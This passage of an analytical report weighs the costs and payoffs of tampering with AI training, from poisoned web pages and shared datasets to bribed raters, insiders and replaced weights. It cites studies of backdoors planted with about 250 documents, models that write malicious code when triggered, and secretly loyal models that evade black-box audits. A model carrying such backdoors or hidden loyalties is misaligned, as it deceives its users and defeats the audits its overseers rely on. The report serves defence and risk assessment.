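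AI developers use the same coding agents to build their next models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. This work involves few decisions compared with card payments, but they include which data to keep, which experiments to run and how to grade the results. If an altered model could influence its successor's training through these decisions, the change might carry over to the successor, and T would then no longer end when the developer retires the altered model.

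### Finance, hiring, medicine and insurance

Models make decisions most often in payments. When somebody pays by card, software estimates the risk of fraud and the bank's system approves or declines the payment in about a second, usually without anyone involved. Visa alone processed about 234 billion transactions in its 2024 financial year. Hardly any of them matter to a given attacker, who cares only about those they would profit from.

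Lenders also use models to approve or refuse routine loans automatically, and tend to pass large or borderline applications to a person. Trading programs place orders without human approval, but many of them follow rules that people wrote. Those programs aren't trained, so tampering with training can't affect them. The AI trading agents in *Fake News, Real Crashes* are a newer kind that reads the news and acts on it.

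Bank staff also use general-purpose assistants. Makridis reports a Gallup finding that 40% of employees in finance used AI frequently at the end of 2025, compared with 19% in retail. These assistants are separate from the models that score payments and loans, so an attacker who altered a popular chatbot might bias an analyst's memo about a borrower without changing the borrower's credit score.

Hiring software ranks or filters applications, usually before a recruiter sees them. An applicant near the bottom of a long list may get no human attention, an effect similar to that of the FBI's triage tools. In a discrimination case, *Mobley v. Workday*, the recruitment-software company Workday told a US court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications since September 2020. That total includes rejections by people who used the software for record-keeping, so it is an upper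 limit on the number the company's models could have influenced.

In medicine, models mostly recommend or inform. The US Food and Drug Administration's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, most of them for radiology, where the software typically measures something in a scan or flags it for a doctor. Health insurers use models to help handle claims and requests for treatment. In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, 84% of 93 US health insurers reported using AI or machine learning. A model that approves simple requests on its own makes decisions, while one that sends doubtful requests to a clinician only recommends. The same insurer may use both kinds, so the survey gives little indication of how many decisions models make.

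Many of the models that score loans, insurance claims and fraud are older statistical systems, which each company trains on its own records. Tampering with one bank's credit model does not affect other banks, so an attacker who wants to affect the whole industry has to pay C again for each company. Shared suppliers are the exception, because one card network, credit-score provider or recruitment platform serves thousands of firms.

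### Few models, many users

General-purpose models are far more concentrated. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google's models also process nearly 32 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute for other companies' software, whose users may not know which model they are relying on.

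Such numbers are far from n. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users. Suppose that one in 10,000 of them asks each week which of two rival products to buy, and the maker of one wants to influence the answer. That gives about 6.2 million targeted decisions a year. If an altered model changed 1% of them and each extra sale brought $5 of profit, that maker would gain about $312,000 a year. This might not cover the cost of the attack, even before allowing for the chance that the tampering fails.

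Concentration also matters because a shared model can push everyone's decisions in the same direction, whereas many of the errors people make separately cancel out. Suppose 10,000 buyers each choose between two equally good suppliers and are equally likely to pick either. Each supplier will get about 5,000 orders, typically give or take about 50. If all the buyers consult one model, and somebody has altered it to make them two percentage points more likely to pick the first supplier, that supplier gains 200 orders on average. With a hundred times as many buyers, the random variation grows only tenfold, to 500 orders, while the bias grows a hundredfold, to 20,000. No individual buyer would notice anything wrong, although the total would look odd to anyone who knew what to expect.

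Using several vendors reduces the effect. If the 10,000 buyers divide equally among three models and the attacker has altered only one, the gain falls from 200 orders to about 67. The buyers could also compare the models' advice, which would help expose the altered one. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments buy AI from several vendors and get the tools for testing a model from someone other than its supplier.

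The US Department of Defense learned the risk of relying on one vendor through a dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading language model on the department's classified networks and the only one in Maven. In early 2026 the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared it a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the department's under-secretary for research and engineering, admitted that it had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't easily switch. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models for classified networks. Fortune (2026) reports that the department also added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which began with only Gemini, at the end of August 2026.

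Developers train their models on much of the same public web text, so poisoned pages could end up in models from several vendors. Using several vendors therefore protects a customer better against an insider at one company than against poisoned web pages. It also helps less if each vendor's model does a separate job. An agency that uses one model for code and another for intelligence summaries has no second model to check the work of either.

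### Company value and capturable value

Anthropic went public in November 2026, in the largest offering on record. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. That valuation is not necessarily how much someone could gain by tampering with Claude.

Anthropic's share price is a poor measure of how many decisions depend on its models. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed 17% above that price, then fell below it within a week, as Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above it, which implies a value of nearly $2.2 trillion. The company's value swung by more than $600bn in about two weeks because investors changed their minds about future profits. The number of loans, strikes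 and lines of code that depended on its models did not change on a similar scale.

In the formula, f·n·g is the part of the value of a developer's models' decisions that an attacker could capture. It is easy to confuse with the full value of those decisions to the people who use them, or with the developer's value to its shareholders, but neither of those belongs in the formula.

A model can be worth very different amounts to its developer, its user and someone who tampers with it. In an invented example, a government agency awards $1bn of contracts a year with the help of an AI model. It pays the developer $1m a year for the model, and that income contributes to the developer's market value. The model's decisions are worth $50m a year to the agency, which saves that much by choosing better suppliers. A dishonest supplier tampers with the model and wins an extra 2% of the contracts by value.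 That brings in $20m of sales, but at a profit margin of 10% the supplier keeps $2m.

If the developer then sells the same model to 1,000 similar agencies, its revenue rises to $1bn a year and its market value rises too. The supplier's gain stays at $2m unless it can also sell to the other agencies. But a foreign intelligence service that wants flaws in as much software as possible gains from each new customer. A developer's growth therefore raises the return on tampering only if the new customers make decisions that the particular attacker can use.

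The attacker's gain can also be much larger than anything the developer earns. Palantir's contract for Maven has a ceiling of just over $1bn, and Anthropic's share of that work can't have been more than a small part of its $1.75 trillion valuation. Neither figure measures what an enemy would gain if Maven failed to mark its missile launchers, and the enemy might pay more for that failure than the US government pays for the whole system.

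## Ways into the training pipeline and what each costs

An enemy willing to pay for a blind spot in Maven would still have to get the change into the model, and the cost of doing so is C in the formula. C depends on where the attacker enters the training pipeline, which could be anywhere from a public web page to the file that holds the finished weights. The entry point also affects p, because some routes give the attacker much more control, and d, because some make the attacker easier to identify.

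### Public pages and code

Anybody can publish a web page or a code repository, so an outsider can reach pretraining without breaking into anything. Banerjee and Aarne consider this relatively easy, but describe it as "spray and pray". The attacker can't control whether the developer's filter keeps the text, whether the developer selects it for training, or whether it changes the model as intended.

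Suppose a developer has a 40% chance of collecting the attacker's pages, a 30% chance of keeping them after filtering, and a 50% chance of including them in the final mix, and the model then has a 20% chance of learning what the attacker wants. Multiplying these chances gives a p of 1.2%. Posting more pages helps less than it might seem, because a filter that rejects one page will probably reject others like it. The attacker also has to wait months for the finished model, and if it behaves normally, they can't tell which step failed.

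The amount of text needed is a smaller obstacle. In experiments by Anthropic, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. Spot checks would probably miss so few documents. If a billion documents include 250 hostile ones, a random sample of a million has about a 78% chance of containing none of them. Developers therefore need automatic filters that check every document, and provenance records that show where each document came from and which training runs used it. These records don't keep out the first hostile page, but once somebody finds it, the developer can remove everything else from the same source and retest the affected models.

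Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether anyone could plant a sophisticated secret loyalty through pretraining data, because such a loyalty may require more precise changes than this indirect method allows.

### Shared datasets

Many developers save time by using datasets that someone else has compiled. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known price for tampering with them. The researchers calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of either of two huge collections of captioned images, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, at less than a fifth of a cent each. Each collection was a list of web addresses from which users downloaded the images themselves. Some of the domain names had expired, so anyone who bought them could have changed what later users received.

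That price applies to 2022. Carlini and colleagues have since warned the datasets' maintainers and recommended publishing a hash of each image, which several datasets now do. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code, so users can reject an image that somebody has swapped. Hashes don't protect against an image that was already malicious when someone compiled the list, and checking them also rules out images that a website has merely resized.

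The share of a dataset is also a poor measure of how much data an attacker needs to control. If the finding about 250 documents carries over to images, 40,000 images would be far more than enough. But many developers of leading models no longer publish their lists of sources, so an outsider can't look up which websites to buy.

A CSET report on shared machine-learning resources recommended that the US government have the most critical datasets, models and tools evaluated for security and offered from a trusted source. This would spare each developer from checking everything alone, but the trusted source would become an attractive target.

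### Downloaded models

To reach developers who build on someone else's model, an attacker needs a copy of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and a way to get other people to use the altered version. The attacker has a high degree of control over the copy, because they can train it in private, test it, and start again until it behaves as intended.

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear showed how little training data it can take to tamper with a model. She is a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of her test. She first gave a model a little extra training to change its coding style, and it kept the new style even when she told it to go back. She then used ten training examples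 to make it write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the victim's computer. The model kept doing this for new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas, and larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones.

The test took about an hour and cost less than $100. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) presented it as evidence that attackers can easily compromise open-weight models in secret. But by Antipov's account, the model produced the flawed code regularly, apparently without needing a trigger, so a company that checked a batch of the model's code for security flaws would have had a fair chance of noticing.

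Adding a trigger makes the change harder to notice, and it needn't cost much more. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes altered models that inserted potentially malicious code every time they were asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but behaved normally on every other task tested. One person made them with a single graphics chip, which ran for 14 minutes to a few hours per model. If such a chip rents for $3 an hour, four hours would cost $12.

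An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without training the model, by editing its weights directly. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, do this to small models that read images and text. Each backdoor cost less than $30, and some edits changed only 0.0003% of the weights, which would be about 9,000 numbers in a model with 3 billion weights.

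Paxton-Fear's model only wrote flawed code, which could do no harm until somebody used it. Coding agents can also run commands. Microsoft's security researchers studied these agents in November 2026, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model) can both lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's computer, and to other malicious activity.

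The result for datasets matters to companies that customise their own agents. A company might download a clean model from a reputable developer and then accidentally corrupt it by training it further on a dataset it checked less carefully.

### Whether a signature is enough

The usual safeguard for a downloaded model is a signed checkpoint. The developer publishes a digitally signed hash of the weights, and users check that their copy matches. Writers on model security disagree about how much protection such measures give.

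Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably find a backdoor by examining a model's weights. It calls for provenance standards and for independent auditors who can inspect the data, filters and training. It also describes a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about a compiler (a program that turns source code into working software) that secretly added a backdoor to every program it built, including later versions of itself. Reading the compiler's source code would not have revealed this.

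*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply by flyingpenguin, objects that the real problem is integrity, which is separate from being unable to reverse-engineer the weights. Its solution is verified records of a model's origins, training that others can reproduce, and files that show when they have been tampered with.

Both sides have a point, but about different attacks. Altering a copy of a published model, as Paxton-Fear did, changes the copy's hash, so a company that accepts only the original developer's signed release is safe from such copies. But if someone tampered with the model before the developer signed it, the signature is valid and the hash matches. Finding the change then requires auditing the training or testing the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies several properties of backdoors in language models, which it presents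 as groundwork for a practical scanner.

### Software dependencies

Developers also rely on other people's code, known as dependencies. CSET notes that common machine-learning tools contain millions of lines of code from thousands of contributors around the world, which gives a malicious contributor many chances to add a flaw.

The attacker has to get hostile code into a library that the developer trusts. If that code runs on the training computers with enough privileges, it could alter data or weights, giving the attacker much of an insider's power. But the attacker often won't know how the developer's system is arranged, and code that interferes with training may crash it. Slowing a rival down takes less precision. Banerjee and Aarne consider it quite plausible that someone would plant bugs or inefficiencies in training software to do this, especially during an AI arms race between the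 United States and China.

Nobody seems to have published a price for this route, but a case from ordinary software gives some idea of the labour involved. A contributor to XZ Utils, a compression program included in many versions of Linux, spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust before adding a backdoor in early 2024. A Microsoft engineer discovered it within weeks. Two years of full-time work by an expert paid $150,000 a year would cost $300,000, although the contributor may also have worked on other things.

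AI may be reducing the effort needed to poison open-source libraries. Defense One (2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, says adversaries increasingly use AI to do this in ways that other AI security programs don't detect. Developers can limit the damage by using fixed, reviewed versions of each library, recording where every component came from, and giving the training software access only to the files it needs.

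### Contractors, raters and users

Post-training uses less data than pretraining, so each example can have more influence. Much of this data is private. Developers create some of it themselves and pay outside companies for the rest, including ratings of a model's answers. An employee at one of these companies can alter the work they submit, but usually sees only a small part of the dataset and may not know how the developer will use it.

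Having several people rate each answer limits what one dishonest rater can do. Suppose 100 raters share the work equally and an attacker bribes one. If a single rater judges each answer, the bribed rater decides 1% of answers. If three raters judge each answer and the majority wins, the bribed rater sees 3% of answers but decides only those on which the other two disagree. If two honest raters disagree 20% of the time, the bribed rater decides 0.6% of all answers.

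One bribed rater has little chance of promoting a plainly bad answer, because honest raters will rarely disagree about it. The protection in such cases is therefore greater than the reduction from 1% to 0.6% suggests. Bribing more raters would give the attacker more control, but each additional person has to be paid and might report the offer. The developer can also look for raters who keep voting against two colleagues who agree.

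Users can also influence training if the developer uses their feedback to improve the model. Banerjee and Aarne warn that attackers could gradually shift the model's behaviour by systematically giving positive ratings to the answers they want. Attackers wouldn't need inside access, but they would need enough accounts for their ratings to affect training.

The number of false ratings needed depends on the topic. If users rate 2,000 answers a month on a specialised subject, 500 false ratings would make up a fifth of the new total. On a subject with 2 million ratings, the same 500 would make up 0.025%. A narrow change therefore takes far fewer false ratings than a broad one. Developers can limit how many ratings they accept from each account, discard groups of accounts that behave alike, and have trusted raters check a sample before using the feedback for training.

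### Insiders and replaced weights

A developer's own staff can reach the data, the training code and the saved versions of the model directly. Banerjee and Aarne expect insiders to succeed more often than outsiders because insiders can see how the filters work. They also think developers probably vet post-training data less carefully than pretraining data. Developers know that people try to poison the public web, but may underestimate the risk from employees.

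Seniority affects what an insider can get away with. Executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need, but their actions attract attention. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work on the data and weights every day and fewer people notice what they do.

An employee who acts alone may spend almost nothing to get access. A foreign intelligence service has to recruit someone, or break in and steal an employee's credentials. In either case, d·L makes up much of the expected cost, because only a limited number of people could have made the change and the company may have logs of what they did.

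The ordinary safeguards are to give employees access only to what they need, require a second person to approve important changes, and keep logs that nobody can edit. These measures are weaker against an executive who can order exceptions.

The last opportunity comes after training, when an attacker replaces the finished weights with an altered version. The attacker needs permission to change files where the developer stores or runs the model. This method gives them the most control because they can prepare and test the replacement elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne think the most promising defence is to sign checkpoints and verify them at each stage of development. A server can then reject weights that don't match the approved version, but the people who control the signatures become a target.

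Banerjee and Aarne are less worried about attackers who edit weights directly. Setting weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise causes a sudden drop in performance. The Purdue and Stony Brook researchers used a less crude method, making targeted edits to a tiny fraction of the weights, and their models behaved normally until the trigger appeared. They used small models, and the method may not work as well on leading ones. Comparing the weights with a signed checkpoint would still catch such an edit, provided the attacker made it after signing.

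### When more control is worth the price

Altering public data is cheap and hard to trace, but the attacker can't tell whether a developer will keep the altered data or what a model will learn from them. Internal access gives the attacker more control, but it costs more and puts the people involved at greater risk of being identified. Which route is more worthwhile depends on the stakes.

Let G be the attacker's gain if the tampering takes hold, which in the formula is f·n·g·T. In an invented comparison, poisoning public pages costs $5,000, has a 0.5% chance of working and carries no risk of identification. Recruiting an insider costs $500,000 and has a 30% chance of working, but there is a 20% chance of identification, which would cost the attacker $5m. The expected returns are:

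Public pages: R = 0.005·G − $5,000

Insider: R = 0.3·G − $500,000 − 0.2 × $5m = 0.3·G − $1.5m

If G is below $1m, neither attack is worthwhile. Between $1m and about $5.1m, poisoning public pages has the higher return. Above that, the insider attack has the higher return, and the difference grows quickly. When G is $20m, poisoning public pages returns $95,000 on average and the insider attack returns $4.5m.

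As a model becomes more valuable, therefore, the way people attack it can change, as well as the number who try. Web filters may be a developer's most important protection when the model is new, but later the developer may need to spend more on controlling staff access and protecting stored weights.

Attackers can also combine the two approaches. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, intelligence officers use stolen credentials to learn about the company's filters, then place poisoned data in public code repositories. The stolen access raises p, though the poison still comes from outside. Developers therefore have a reason to restrict who can read their filters as well as who can change the data.

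### What the prices leave out

The published prices of $30, $60 and $100 mostly cover computing or web addresses. They don't include skilled labour, failed attempts or the risk of getting caught. If a specialist costs $1,000 a day and takes three working weeks to design and test a change, the labour adds $15,000, at least 150 times the cost of Paxton-Fear's test.

The largest omission is the cost of getting people to use the altered model. Paxton-Fear altered a copy that nobody relied on for decisions, so the attack would have earned nothing. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosts more than a million of them, and a new upload from an unknown account has to compete with them for users.

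An attacker can get around this by impersonating a trusted organization. Hive Security, a security blog, reports that a fake OpenAI repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and recorded 244,000 downloads in 18 hours before its removal. Even if that count is accurate, it doesn't show how many people ran the files or used them for anything important.

The cheap tests also provide little evidence about the cost of tampering with the leading commercial models, because the people who ran them already had the weights they wanted to change. An outsider has no copy of Claude's or Gemini's weights, and altering a stolen copy would not affect customers unless the attacker could replace the original with it. To change what those customers receive, the attacker has to go through public data, a supplier, user feedback or the company's own systems. A price of $100 for altering an open-weight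 model is no guide to C for any of these routes.

The table combines the published prices with rough judgements about access and control.

| Entry point | Access needed | Control over the result | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pages and code | Ability to publish online | Low | Writing and hosting; possibly a few thousand dollars or less |
| Shared datasets | Control of some sources or of the dataset | Low to medium | $60 for 0.01% of either of two image datasets in 2022; hashes now block that method where users check them |
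| Downloaded models | A copy of an open-weight model | High over the copy, low over who uses it | Under $30 to under $100 in published tests, plus labour and the cost of getting it adopted |
| Software dependencies | Ability to add code to a trusted library | Low to high, depending on what the code can reach | No published price; possibly years of skilled work |
| Contractors and raters | Paid work on the data, or a bribe to someone who does it | Medium, over a small share of the data | Wages or bribes for each person |
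| User feedback | Many user accounts | Low and gradual | Rises with the number of ratings on the topic |
| Insiders | An employee's access, legitimate or stolen | High | Little for a lone employee, much more for recruitment or a break-in; high risk of identification |
| Replacement of finished weights | Permission to change stored or running models | Very high | Preparing the altered model, plus the cost of insider access or a break-in |

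## What tampering can make a model do

Altered data in a training run helps an attacker only if the model learns the intended behaviour from it. In the formula, the chance that the model learns the behaviour and keeps it until release is part of p, and the reliability of the behaviour after release limits f. Researchers have measured both, first on simple statistical models and more recently on language models.

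### Hiding a warming trend

Mei and Zhu worked out how an attacker could get the most from the smallest change to the data. One of their examples uses 101 yearly counts, from 1900 to 2000, of the days that ice covered Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. An ordinary linear regression, which fits the straight line with the smallest total squared error, gives a slope of −0.1 days per year, so the lake lost about ten frozen days over the century. The imaginary attacker wants to hide this warming trend and can alter the counts, but not the years or the method.

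Mei and Zhu write the attacker's problem as a sum to minimise:

attacker's objective = attacker's risk + attacker's effort

"Risk" here means how far the learned model falls short of what the attacker wants, and "effort" measures how much the altered data differ from the original. The attacker controls only the data, and the learning method then produces the model from them, so the attacker has to predict what model each possible change would produce. In the lake example, the risk is zero if the line is flat or rising and infinite if it still falls, so the attacker looks for the smallest change to the data that flattens the line.

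What counts as smallest depends on how one measures effort. A count has more influence on the slope the further it is from the middle year, 1950. Adding one frozen day in year t raises the slope by

(t − 1950) / 85,850

where 85,850 is the sum of all the squared distances from 1950. An extra day in 2000 therefore does five times as much as an extra day in 1960.

Suppose effort is the sum of the squared changes. Changing one count by ten days then takes 100 units of effort, while changing ten counts by one day each takes only 10, so spreading the change out takes less effort. The attack that takes the least effort changes each year's count by 0.1 × (t − 1950) days, where t is the year. It removes five days from 1900, leaves 1950 unchanged and adds five days to 2000, which rotates the series around its midpoint until the line is flat.

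If effort is instead measured as the total number of days changed, the attacker does best to put all of the change where a day has the most influence. Mei and Zhu's solution alters only the last point. With a slope of −0.1, that means adding about 172 frozen days to the year 2000. The total is smaller than the 255 days of the first attack, but anyone who plotted the data would notice the change.

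Each measure suits a different attacker. Someone who controls the whole file and worries about a suspicious reader would prefer a hundred small changes, while someone who has to bribe a separate record-keeper for each year would rather change one count.

Planning an attack also reduces the effort it takes. In another of Mei and Zhu's experiments, the attacker wanted a spam filter trained on 4,601 emails to ignore the word "credit". The best attack took 232 units of effort, while a simpler one with the same result took 390. But their attacker knows exactly how the learning method works, which they call a strong assumption, and their mathematics applies to methods with a single best solution that is easy to find. Language models don't meet that condition, so experiments are needed to find out how much poisoned data an attack on them would take.

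### How many documents a language model needs

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage matters. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

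The planted behaviour was a simple backdoor. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when a trigger appeared in the input and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

None of the 24 models trained with 100 poisoned documents learned the backdoor. All 48 models trained with 250 or 500 did, and their perplexity rose by more than 200. The threshold was therefore between 100 and 250 documents at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

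The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter one. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier research, the largest model would have required 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents.

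Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But the model needed more of them when they arrived bunched together, perhaps because learning takes a certain number of separate updates.

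Fine-tuning gave similar results. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, the number of poisoned examples determined the attack's success even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests and scored about as well as before on standard tests.

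Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size. This is plausible, because the number needed stayed the same while the clean data grew more than twentyfold, but Souly and colleagues tested no models above 13 billion parameters. They also tested only narrow behaviours, and they leave open whether more complex ones need more data.

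A backdoor also has to survive the rest of training. When Souly and colleagues gave the poisoned Pythia models at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, the German backdoor weakened slowly, and how slowly depended on how the poison had been mixed in. They report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, which is a harder test. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors in a model from Anthropic's Claude family could survive safety training, especially in larger models, but they planted theirs by fine-tuning an already trained model.

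The value of p for this attack therefore depends heavily on whether one measures it in the base model or in the released assistant. Once 250 poisoned documents are in the data, the chance that the base model learns to produce gibberish is close to 1, but the chance that the released assistant still does so could be close to 0, based on Souly and colleagues' evidence.

### Medical errors and planted beliefs

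Few attackers would pay to make a model produce gibberish. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) reports an attack closer to a real decision, which replaced 0.001% of a training set of 100 billion tokens with false information about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles totalling a million tokens, about 2.4 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful medical content than a clean one, and such models did just as well on the usual medical benchmarks.

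This attack needs no trigger, so it reaches everyone who asks about the subject, but its effect on any one answer is small (in the formula, n is large and f is low). It would be of little use to someone who wanted to change one patient's treatment, though it could add many wrong answers across millions of questions.

An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), tested whether planted beliefs survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then put the models through ordinary post-training. One of their four attacks was meant to change what a model believes, for example which of two products is better. That attack and two others still had a measurable effect after post-training. The fourth, a backdoor for obtaining harmful answers, mostly disappeared. Souly and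 colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally train larger models on more.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Post-training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it works against a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. It usually doesn't cover which of two cameras is better, so it may leave a planted preference for one of them intact. If this is right, attackers should find it easiest to plant opinions on subjects that developers don't think to train on.

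Work from 2026 extends these results to newer models and to safety systems. Draganov and colleagues used fine-tuning data to transfer a fondness for the United Kingdom from one model to others, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. An altered model would name the UK when asked for its favourite country. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that Bowers and colleagues found 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier that screens a chatbot's conversations for harmful content. This finding matters for f because a second system that can overrule the model offers less protection if the attacker can alter that system too.

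### Easy and hard targets

An attacker sometimes needs to change one particular decision. Researchers usually test this kind of targeted poisoning on randomly chosen targets and report the average success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that this average is misleading.

Xu and colleagues tested small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten categories. The attacker could slightly change 1% of the training images and wanted the finished model to put one specific test picture in a chosen wrong category. The researchers took 100 pictures of planes, tried all nine wrong categories for each, and repeated every attack eight times. On average, the attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time. In 58.67% of the 900 cases the attack worked all eight times, but in 17.44% it worked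 less than 40% of the time.

Xu and colleagues could often predict which pictures would be hard to attack. They trained many clean models from different starting points and recorded how consistently the models classified each picture correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the planes that the models got right most consistently, and 93.83% of the time on those they got right least consistently.

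The gap between hard and easy targets widened when the attacker could alter fewer images. For pictures of dogs, an attacker who could alter 1% of the images succeeded about 96% of the time on the hard targets and 99% on the easy ones. With 0.1%, or 50 images, the rates were 26% and 66%.

A smuggler who needs a scanner to miss a particular container can't switch to an easier one. If a miss is worth $1m to the smuggler, an attack with the average success rate has an expected gain of about $789,000, but an attack on a hard target might have an expected gain of $473,000 or less. Important decisions may also tend to be hard targets, if developers test them most carefully and the model gets them right most consistently.

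The attacker in these experiments knew the training data, the model's design and the training method, and Xu and colleagues note that attacks become much weaker without this knowledge. On a dataset with 200 categories, their measure no longer predicted which pictures were hard to target. They also left out backdoors, where success depends more on the trigger than on the target, so an attacker who can place a trigger in the input avoids much of the difficulty of hard targets.

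### What each planted behaviour is worth

The dishonest supplier from the earlier example, who wants contracts from a government agency that uses an AI model, could aim for any of four results.

Sabotage would make the model worse at comparing bids. The agency would make more mistakes, but these would help the supplier's rivals as often as the supplier. Sabotage is more useful to someone who benefits when the model fails, such as a rival developer or a hostile state. Banerjee and Aarne think even states are unlikely to invest much in it yet, but expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons and their development.

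A general bias, for instance towards companies from the supplier's country, would win the supplier some contracts, but it would share the benefit with every other company from that country. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the least worrying way to turn a model to an attacker's purposes, because anyone who asked the model enough questions about the bias could detect it. They add that removing a bias is harder than finding it, because developers can't easily trace it to particular training examples, and later training may suppress only its obvious forms.

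With a backdoor, the supplier could put the trigger in its own bids and keep the whole benefit. The model would treat all other bids normally, so the change might last longer, which increases T. But the attacker has to get the trigger into the input at the right moment, or choose one that occurs there naturally. The backdoor does only what the attacker planned during training. If the agency starts using the model to write its tender requirements instead of comparing bids, a backdoor that raises the supplier's score would no longer help the supplier.

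A secretly loyal model could adapt to its situation, for example by writing requirements that only the supplier meets, advising the agency against splitting a contract, or doing nothing in a month when auditors are checking. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that an attacker specifies a fixed response when planting a backdoor, but a goal when planting a loyalty. To pursue that goal, the model has to know who the principal is and what they want, recognise an opportunity, and judge whether acting is too risky. All of this makes a loyalty the most valuable of the four and the hardest to plant.

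### How broad a loyalty can be

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour, from prompts containing a single password to every conversation. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one fixed output to whatever would help the principal most. The table gives an invented example for each combination.

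| | One fixed action | Any action that helps the principal |
|---|---|---|
| **Activates in a narrow situation** | Adds a particular flaw to code when a password appears. Researchers have built models like this. | Works for the principal by any available means once it sees a password. Still conjecture. |
| **Activates in any situation** | Expresses a preference for the principal whenever the subject comes up. Researchers have planted simple preferences. | Looks for ways to help the principal in every task. Still conjecture. |

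The best evidence on how far someone can move from the top left of the table comes from Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models to encourage extreme actions that would help one politician, but only with users whose extreme views pointed that way, and to behave like ordinary assistants with everyone else. The models had to recognise a kind of situation and respond to it, because there was no fixed password or reply.

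All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations designed to bring it out. They showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the right conditions, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Audits that relied only on questioning the models mostly failed to reveal the loyalty.

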